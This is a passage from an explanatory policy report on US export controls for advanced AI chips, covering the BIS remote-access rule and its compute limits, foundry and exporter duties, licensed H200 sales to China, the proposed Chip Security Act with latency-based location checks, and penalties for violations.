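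Note 3 to the new section is meant to prevent that. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks have to cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use. The supplier can still resolve the doubt before shipping the chips, for example with other evidence about the customers.

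Suppliers must ask about more of a customer's ownership than the licence requirement depends on. A Singapore start-up with a 15% Chinese investor is not necessarily a restricted customer, because its headquarters and its ultimate parent's may both be in Singapore. The supplier still has to find out about the investor, because BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, and a small shareholding can be the first visible sign of one.

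This is difficult for Malaysian operators, since most have promised their customers confidentiality. If an operator keeps that promise, its supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use and may have to stop the sale. A colocation company may not know the answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that existing contracts will need to change, both between data centres and their customers and between those customers and their own customers.

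The note also gives suppliers a strong reason to demand more than the law requires. Nvidia, for example, would risk much more by supplying the wrong data centre than the very little it would lose by turning away one small customer. The Straits Times reported in late November that Singapore's government had not confirmed reports of halted Nvidia shipments. For an operator that can't get chips elsewhere, the supplier's questionnaire may matter more than the wording of the regulation.

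### How much computing the limit allows

National Law Review translated the limit into hardware using manufacturers' published speeds.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
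| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

TPP can overstate how useful a chip is for training, as the B300 shows. A chip is rated by the highest TPP it reaches in any number format, and the B300 outperforms the B200 mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. A customer therefore reaches the limit with a third fewer B300s than B200s, even though the two chips train models in 16-bit arithmetic at about the same speed.

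For frontier AI, 758 H100s is a very small number. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of more than 2,000 times as many. With the same power per chip as Colossus, 758 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts, so a data centre far too small to need a Singapore licence could easily exceed the American limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

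At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the EU's lower threshold | 4 days |
| 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Evo 2 | 12 weeks |
| 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the first large Apertus model | 8½ months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 386 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American state laws | 10½ years |
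| 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly today's leading models | 106 years |

Five GB200 racks would take 357 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could halve all of these times, but a Chinese developer still couldn't build a rival to the leading models with the computing power the rule lets it rent from one data centre. BIS could have set the limit much higher if it wanted to catch only frontier training runs. The 2023 order's threshold for large clusters was about 130 times as high at 16 bits.

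The low limit makes more sense if the aim is also to restrict the running of models. In the rule, BIS refers to computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Even at 10% utilisation, 758 H100s could generate about 375,000 tokens a second, enough to answer more than 12,000 people at once at 30 tokens a second each. They could also run many hacking agents. Such a cluster can also handle the smaller experiments and fine-tuning runs that precede a frontier model.

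A low limit also makes it harder to get around the limit by splitting an order. A developer could stay under it by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If the developer managed to train across all ten sites, the 7,500 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 39 days, but connecting the sites well enough to do so might make them linked data centres. Gathering 100,000 H100s this way would take more than 130 operators, which is hardly practical.

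However, the rule also covers many customers with no connection to weapons or frontier AI. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the limit pays about $13 million a year, which is a large account for most data centres but well within the budget of a carmaker or a bank. The rule's costs will therefore include checks and lawyers' fees, as well as lost business if operators decide that such customers are not worth the trouble of a licence.

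TPP measures speed, and the limit, as the law firms describe it, has no minimum duration. A restricted customer that used all 24,000 chips of a machine like JUPITER for one hour would far exceed the limit while performing only 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. A customer that used 750 H100s for a year would stay below it and perform about 270 times as much. BIS could fix this mismatch by adding a limit on chip-hours, which operators already record for billing.

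### The deadline for existing customers

A data centre that was providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule took effect, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that applying by then is not enough. An operator that applied in mid-December would therefore need BIS to decide within about two months.

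The rule does not define a significant volume. The sensible reading is more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had in mind. But the provision's wording does not set that threshold, so an operator that uses 600 H100s to serve a Chinese company would have good reason to ask BIS before February.

It is also unclear which rule such an operator would be violating. Suppose a data centre in Thailand lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since. There has been no new export since 19 November, and the use hasn't changed, so the general prohibition in § 744.24 does not obviously apply. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

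In practice, the threat of export restrictions may be enough to make the Thai operator comply. It will want newer chips before long, and the restrictions could stop it from buying them. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, so the operator's own government may put pressure on it too.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover remote customers?

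BIS claims in the new rule that the 2023 headquarters test in § 744.23 of the EAR already applies to some remote customers. On this reading, an exporter needs a licence if a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS takes to mean that the company uses more than 50% of the centre's computing power. BIS adds that companies that have broken this requirement should report themselves.

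The two tests can give different results for the same operator. The table shows what a supplier would need if it knew how many H100s would go to a restricted customer.

| H100s for the restricted customer | Share of the site | Aggregate TPP | Licence under § 744.23, as BIS reads it | Licence under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 4.7 million | yes | no |
| 500 of 5,000 | 10% | 7.9 million | no | no |
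| 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 15.8 million | no | yes |
| 2,000 of 3,000 | 67% | 31.7 million | yes | yes |

The claim about the past matters more than the extra cases because, if BIS is right, suppliers may have been breaking the law since 2023 whenever they knew that a Malaysian data centre would mainly serve one Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect making its prohibition retroactive.

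BIS's reading is reasonable. If a Singapore firm buys 3,000 chips because a Beijing company has agreed to rent them all for five years, it is fair to say the chips are "for" the Beijing company. The 50% figure is harder to defend as an interpretation, because the rule contained no percentage.

BIS's own record also counts against it, because the agency had twice stated that computing services were outside the EAR and didn't withdraw those opinions in 2023. Wiley Rein and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both say that restricted companies were able to obtain remote access before November 2026. These firms advise the companies that would have to report themselves, so they have an interest in the narrower reading. Still, a supplier that read the opinions in 2024 could understandably have concluded that it needed no licence, and it may have been right. The dispute matters less for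 future sales because the clearer limit in § 744.24 now covers most large rentals.

### Whether BIS had the power to do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports everything in the rule, because part of the rule regulates services that one foreign company provides to another.

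The doubt is stronger because Congress has been considering a bill to grant this power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). There is also a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when the rule came out. BIS had argued for the bill, which a court could take as an admission that it lacked the power, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have.

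Older practice gives BIS some support. Export licences for supercomputers used to include security safeguard plans, which limited remote use as a condition of the licence. Refusing to license chip exports to a data centre that will serve a Chinese company is similar. BIS therefore has its strongest case when it restricts new shipments.

BIS's position is weaker once the chips are abroad, because it has to argue that a data centre changes a chip's "end use" when it takes on a new customer, even though the chip stays in the same rack and does the same kind of work. The February deadline for existing services has the weakest basis, since there may be no change at all. Few companies that depend on BIS for licences would want to challenge the rule in court. One that did would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, which exempts BIS's decisions from much of the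 usual court review of agency rules.

### American data centres and Chinese universities

A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Norway may still be able to rent them in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, and neither has happened to chips in an American data centre. National Law Review concludes that the rule, as written, does not cover computing rented from a site in the United States.

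One argument for treating American sites differently is that the authorities can inspect them with a warrant and quickly cut off a customer, which they can't do in Malaysia. But they have to know that the customer exists, and the 2024 proposal to make American clouds verify foreign customers never took effect. A large Chinese customer that isn't on a sanctions list may therefore now face closer checks at an American company's data centre in Frankfurt than at one the company runs in Ohio. The Remote Access Security Act might correct this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes it as a bill to clarify that American export law covers some foreign access to computing hosted in the United States.

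Universities are less clearly a gap. In its preamble, BIS describes the control in § 744.24 as covering an "entity" headquartered in the restricted countries, which clearly includes universities. The 2023 headquarters test also uses "entity". The law firms' accounts of § 744.24, however, refer to "companies", and a public university such as Tsinghua in Beijing is not ordinarily a company.

The purpose of the rule favours the broader meaning. BIS already restricts some Chinese universities through its Entity List, so it is unlikely to have meant to exempt them here. A European public centre that wants to give a Chinese university a large share of a machine should assume that the rule applies, or get a written answer from BIS. The question will come up only for large allocations. A joint climate project using 50 H100s, for example, comes to less than 0.8 million TPP, well below the limit under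 either meaning.

Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027. BIS could use them to settle the meaning of "company" and "significant volume", but the rule applies in the meantime.

### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority for future cases. BIS would still have to write the rules that set a limit in TPP and decide which customers need a licence. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need more extensive customer checks and records of individual transactions if the bill becomes law. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

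The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Representative Brian Mast, would mainly let Congress review and block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill would also make some exports easier by letting trusted American companies that meet security standards send chips to data centres in other countries without a licence for each shipment.

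The bill's exemption thus depends on who runs the data centre and § 744.24 on who uses it, so the two could conflict if a trusted American company wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to a Chinese customer. If the exemption overrode § 744.24, Chinese companies could rent computing power from American clouds abroad that foreign clouds could no longer sell them without a licence. Congress could prevent this by adding the same limit on restricted customers to the security standards.

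## What chip and server makers must check, report and track

An Nvidia chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia designs it in the United States, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a packaging company attaches its memory, and a server maker builds it into a machine and ships it. American export law puts duties on these companies. The foundry must know who designed the chip, and the exporter may need a licence for the destination country. Congress is close to adding a duty to check where the chip is after the sale.

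### At the foundry

A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies have designed, and a dishonest designer has good reason to understate what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained how foundries could miss this when it issued its due-diligence rule for them in January 2025. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit for controlled chips. A customer could also order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine them into a more powerful product. Contracts may forbid the foundry to study the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

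The 2025 rule therefore starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. It presumes that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The foundry then needs an export licence unless it can overcome the presumption. Makers of phone processors also use these processes, so the rule affects many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

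A foundry could originally overcome the presumption in three ways. The simplest was to show that BIS had approved the designer or that the designer met the conditions for "authorised" status. Alternatively, either the foundry or a packaging company approved by BIS could attest that the finished product had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The usual limit was 30 billion.

Authorised status is a temporary substitute for approval. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It also agrees to give the foundry information about its orders, which the foundry passes on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit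 (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. An applicant remains authorised for 180 days after it applies, so a company that applies on the last day keeps its status until 29 June 2027 while it waits for a decision.

#### What changed in November

According to National Law Review, the Remote Access Rule removed the two transistor-count routes for any designer located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and for any designer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. (D:1 and D:4 are lists of countries that BIS watches for reasons of national security and missile technology.) Either condition is enough, so the rule covers both a German company's design office in Penang, Malaysia, and a Malaysian company's design office in Munich.

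| Designer | Can the foundry overcome the presumption? |
|---|---|
| approved by BIS | yes |
| authorised | yes, while the status lasts |
| neither, with no link to the listed countries | yes, with a transistor-count attestation |
| neither, located in or owned from a listed country | no longer, so the foundry needs a licence |

A Singapore start-up that designs a 20-billion-transistor chip for cars now generally needs BIS's approval, because companies headquartered in Singapore can't be authorised. Previously, it could have relied on its packaging company's attestation.

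The November rule also requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence before shipping certain AI chips to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this immediately affects Israel, which has many chip designers but is outside the groups whose companies can be authorised. Any Israeli AI-chip company that BIS hasn't already approved now depends on its foundry getting a licence.

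These changes make foundries focus more on the designer than on the chip. That makes it harder to pass off an AI chip as something weaker, but BIS says that Chinese buyers have used shell companies and intermediaries. A foundry that accepts a false account of a designer's ownership can still make a chip it shouldn't. The burden on honest designers depends on how quickly BIS decides on their applications. BIS expected the April extension to produce about 20 more approved designers, a small number for a worldwide industry.

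### At the sale

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a Singapore cloud company may need a licence to sell its used H100s to another company in Singapore. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

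This licence is separate from the one in § 744.24, which depends on whether a data centre serves Chinese companies. If a university in São Paulo wants one server with eight H100s for its own physicists, the server is far below that section's limit of 12 million TPP, but the supplier may still need a licence because the server is going to Brazil. The rule removed an exception for small amounts of computing power and, according to National Law Review, left only a few others, including one for chips that a company imports for manufacturing.

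BIS decides case by case, considering the effect on American security, how well export controls work in the buyer's country, and how far that country's government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore's reluctance to enforce other countries' export controls may therefore now count against its companies.

A&O Shearman sets out how BIS treats applications for other destinations, and the result is a little surprising:

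| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| most allied countries, such as Norway | only if the use or the customer requires one | depends on the reason |
| the five countries | yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered | case by case |
| D:1 and D:4 countries | yes | presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | yes, unless all parties have prior approval | presumption of approval |
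| China and Macau, up to roughly the H200 | yes | case by case, with conditions |
| China and Macau above that level, and the rest of D:5 | yes | presumption of denial |

On paper, then, a buyer in Singapore faces a stricter review than one in a country on BIS's national-security list. BIS says the five-country licence is needed because chips may be passed on, a risk that is high where many chips arrive and many companies trade in them. That is a reasonable ground for checking shipments to Singapore and Malaysia, but it doesn't explain why Brazil is one of the five, since American concern about remote access and smuggling has centred on South-East Asia.

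The old terms still applied to chips already on their way when the rule came out, if they arrived within 30 days, or by 19 December.

#### American buyers and the monthly report

The five-country licence does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A server maker can therefore keep supplying Microsoft's sites in Malaysia without a licence, but it has to report each shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the contents:

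- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any further end users
- the chip's export classification, product name and stock number
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

The deadline can be very short. For a shipment that leaves on Friday 29 January 2027, the report is due the following Monday. An exporter therefore needs to collect most of this information before shipping, including the identity of the ultimate parent of every company involved.

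The reports will show BIS where large American companies are building up AI computing in these countries, and how quickly. They will be less useful for tracing smuggled chips, because they include the product's stock number, which is the same for every unit of a model, but not the serial numbers of individual chips. If somebody finds 500 B200s in Shenzhen, the reports might show which companies received B200s, but not which of them lost these 500.

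The exclusion is based on the assumption that BIS can hold an American company to account more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage, because a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence before it can buy the same server. Section 744.24 still limits what both can rent to Chinese companies.

### Selling H200-class chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse any licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this in January for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it.

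The exporter still needs a licence, and it must certify several things to have BIS consider the application case by case.

**Supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exporting it must not delay any American order. The exporter must also certify that making chips for China won't take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

**Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. For example, if American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. Those chips would have almost 30% as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Each product has its own cap, including AMD's chips. The cap for the H200 will stop growing as American buyers move on to newer chips.

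**Testing.** An independent laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before export. It can test a sample instead of every chip, but it must choose the sample itself. It checks the chips' processing performance, memory and connections to other chips against the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the deal. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to go through the United States to reach China. The case-by-case policy covered only exports from the United States, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else.

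**Customers.** The Chinese recipient must have physical security and check its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all of its customers. The company might be unwilling to give that list to the American government, and Chinese law might not allow it to.

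The tests can establish that a shipment contains chips no more powerful than an H200. But once the chips are in China, American officials can't easily inspect them or learn who is using them, so the conditions on customers depend almost entirely on the recipient's honesty. The promises that buyers of American supercomputers made in the 1990s had the same weakness. BIS has a little more leverage here because a recipient that breaks its promises may not get the next shipment.

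Under the policy in January, a Beijing company could apply for H200s in Beijing under case-by-case review, but BIS would presumptively refuse them for its subsidiary in Singapore, where American officials could have checked on the chips more easily. According to A&O Shearman's account of the policy since November, case-by-case review also extends to companies headquartered in China, which would remove much of this anomaly.

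BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, but the policy may now have little effect. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard in December, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It did earn $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Another bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of chips in the B200's class for at least 18 months.

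### After the sale: the Chip Security Act

None of these duties shows where a chip is a year after delivery. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to equip advanced AI chips sent abroad with a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply to exports to every foreign country, including chips for a public supercomputer in Germany.

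The bill is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence act. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last of the lawmakers involved to approve its inclusion, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chip-making machines. Eastland reports that the three bills changed very little in the negotiations. The combined text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it. The White House often asks for changes at this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had led a successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips.

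#### Audits, attestations or signals

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows site inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip that indicate its location.

An attestation is the cheapest of these. The operator declares that it still has the 5,000 chips it bought, and the exporter keeps the declaration. An honest operator will discover any missing servers when it counts them, but an attestation won't catch a smuggler, who will lie about the count.

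In an audit, somebody visits the data centre and counts the chips. Audits suit places where chips have no connection to the internet, such as a foreign defence laboratory. They take a lot of work, and the Commerce Department fell far behind on similar visits in the 1990s. Auditors should also record serial numbers, since an operator that had sold 1,000 chips could otherwise borrow 1,000 from a nearby operator for the day of the audit.

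Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be unannounced. An operator that knows the date can prepare for the audit. Rehman is not a lawyer and calls the post lightly researched, but this criticism is based on the wording that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That wording would still let the Commerce Department order surprise visits, though a foreign government might not let American auditors arrive without notice.

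#### The deadlines

Rehman also compares the March text with the May 2025 version, which gave the department much less time. The dates below apply if the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| chips sent abroad need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| exporters must report failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
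| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce can require the stronger mechanisms | mandatory | optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, so the department can act sooner. But an AI chip may be two or three generations old by the last deadline. The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so the department probably couldn't use it to demand techniques that manufacturers have yet to invent. The duty begins when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they move.

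The reporting duty could be the most demanding part. Exporters would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination, so they would have to report a chip that has stopped responding even if there is no sign of theft. The bill allows a reasonable time for repairs first. A site with 100,000 chips would generate 100 reports a month if one in a thousand were still unresponsive at the end of each month. BIS would need a way to tell broken servers from stolen ones, and an on-site audit is probably the most reliable.

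The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a register of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory. It would fill the gap left by the monthly reports if it included serial numbers.

### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Reply times are a more reliable guide to a chip's location because no signal can travel faster than light. The location a chip reports isn't enough on its own, since the owner could falsify it. A satellite-positioning receiver wouldn't help much either, because it might have no reception inside a data centre and the owner could feed it false signals.

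The check works in four steps:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, which confirms that the reply comes from that key.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because it doesn't know the number. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

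maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (ms) × 200 ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A careful verifier would allow for a radio or satellite link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond and raises the limit to 1,500 km.

A slow reply proves very little, since a chip next door can be slow because the network is busy. Only a fast reply is evidence. To rule out that a chip is in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, the reply has to arrive before a signal could have made the journey:

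| Server in | Distance to the nearest point | Reply needed within, by fibre | Reply needed within, by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms |

Many of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, so an honest operator there should pass easily. In northern Vietnam the method may be useless, because ordinary network delays could use up the whole millisecond.

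Signing also takes time, but where there is enough margin, as in Singapore, it is safer for the verifier not to subtract that time from the measured delay. If the verifier subtracted 5 milliseconds and a smuggler found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 400 km further away than calculated.

#### What a fast reply leaves open

A smuggler can't defeat the check with a relay. If the chips are in Shenzhen and a relay in Singapore passes on the challenge, the signal still needs about 26 milliseconds to get to Shenzhen and back by fibre. The smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device near the server, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key.

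A reply also shows only where the chip was at that moment. Chips that reply on Monday could be on a ship by Wednesday, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how often to check their location. If a smuggler keeps the chips offline, the server gets no reply, which shows only that something is wrong.

Location checks, like Malaysia's planned chip counts, don't show who is using the chips remotely. They help enforce the rules on shipments but do almost nothing to enforce § 744.24.

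#### What is known from practice

Network engineers have long used reply times to estimate where ordinary internet servers are, so the basic physics is not in doubt. But the operators of those servers are not usually trying to hide their location. A convincing trial for AI chips would have to measure how quickly a chip signs a reply while it is training a model, and how often chips miss the deadline even though they are where their owners say they are. Independent experts would also have to try to steal the signing key.

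The debate has relied more on companies' statements than on published results of this kind. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

### The dispute over feasibility and security

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that, by Foster's account, the representatives never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but he took part in the technical discussions he described.

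The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everybody agrees that an operator can count its chips and sign a declaration. Under the March text, that would be enough if the Commerce Department accepted it, and verification need only be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable". The industry's objection is therefore weak against the bill as a whole. It is stronger against a compulsory signal from every chip, which the department could require but the bill doesn't.

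Nvidia's own product has weakened the objection further. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, with the defence bill nearly finished, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave) outside the United States to use the software. According to Eastland, it can track the processors' locations for audits by the American government.

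Fleet Intelligence might well meet the bill's requirement, which allows software mechanisms. However, an operator controls the computers that run the software and could remove it or try to feed it false data. The contractual requirement to use it applies to neoclouds, and Nvidia's main sanction is refusing to sell them more chips. It does not cover a foreign university or public supercomputing centre that buys its own machine.

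Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. Any program that reports to the outside gives hackers another target, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A centre that does confidential research may not want an American company to know when its machine is running. Reply-time checks can limit this problem, because the chip only has to sign a random number, without sending anything about its work.

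China has also objected on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would invite hackers. A location check gives nobody the power to read a customer's data or turn the chip off, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the code does nothing else. The bill's requirement would also apply to chips sold to China under licence, which would give Chinese officials another reason to steer their data centres towards domestic chips.

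Foster also intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would deal with smugglers who keep chips offline, because the chips might be worthless without a valid licence. It would also bring the technology much closer to what China says it fears, because whoever issues the licences could stop a chip from working by declining to renew its licence. A European public centre that expects to run its machine for six years would want to know who decides on renewals and what happens to its climate simulations if the licence server breaks down.

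## Who is liable when the rules are broken or a model causes harm

Different laws cover breaking a rule and causing harm, and a data centre that rents out chips has much more to fear from penalties for breaking rules than from claims for compensation. A company that breaks an export rule owes the government a penalty even if nobody is harmed. If hackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital, a patient injured as a result wants compensation, whether or not the companies that helped to build the model obeyed the rules.

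### Penalties for breaking export rules

Most US export violations carry civil liability without proof of intent. The maximum penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, according to an advisory on Mondaq for data centres that host GPU servers. An exporter that ships $30 million of servers without a required licence therefore risks a penalty of up to $60 million, even if a clerk forgot to apply.

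Section 744.24 of the EAR, the rule on renting to Chinese companies, leaves more room for honest mistakes because its licence requirement depends on what the supplier knew or is presumed to have known. A supplier that made proper checks but was still deceived by a customer may not have broken the rule.

Criminal liability applies to wilful breaches, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which removes a company's export privileges and makes it illegal for others to supply it with items subject to the EAR. A cloud company that needs new chips every few years could survive most fines more easily than a denial order.

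The exporter is responsible for getting the licence, but the chips remain subject to American law after they arrive. Mondaq's advisory warns foreign data centres that buying GPUs they know were exported without a licence is a violation. Even an operator that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable for restricted chips or users in its building, including those of a sub-tenant. The advisory comes from a law firm that sells compliance advice. A case against such an operator would often depend on what it knew, but an operator that had never asked whose servers it houses would have little to show an investigator.

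Never owning a chip may not protect a cloud reseller from liability, as the case of Exyte, a German engineering company, shows. Exyte's Shanghai affiliate used a local distributor to get flowmeters, controllers and other ordinary parts from Chinese suppliers to a factory owned by SMIC, a Chinese chip maker on the Entity List. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* explains that BIS penalised Exyte for "causing" the suppliers' violations, although Exyte did not transfer the parts itself. A reseller that finds a Malaysian data centre for a restricted customer could face the same charge.

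### What recent cases have cost

Exyte reported itself to BIS and paid $1.5 million. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid about $252.5 million, the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed in a case of its own. It had sent partly built machines to South Korea for assembly and testing and then on to SMIC, on the theory, which BIS rejected, that this work made them foreign products. BIS also required two compliance audits and imposed a three-year denial order, which it suspended for as long as the company pays and carries out the audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

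| Company | Goods | Value | Penalty | Share of the maximum (twice the value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, January 2026 | parts for a chip factory | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 26% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | chip-making equipment | $126 million | $252.5 million | 100% |
| Bosch, June 2026 | goods and software for Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 25%, if the usual maximum applied to all the sales |

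The Bosch figures come from *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026). Bosch cooperated with the government and became the first company to escape criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Three cases are too few to show that disclosure or cooperation lowers penalties, but a company that discovers a violation has good reason to consider reporting it before BIS finds out.

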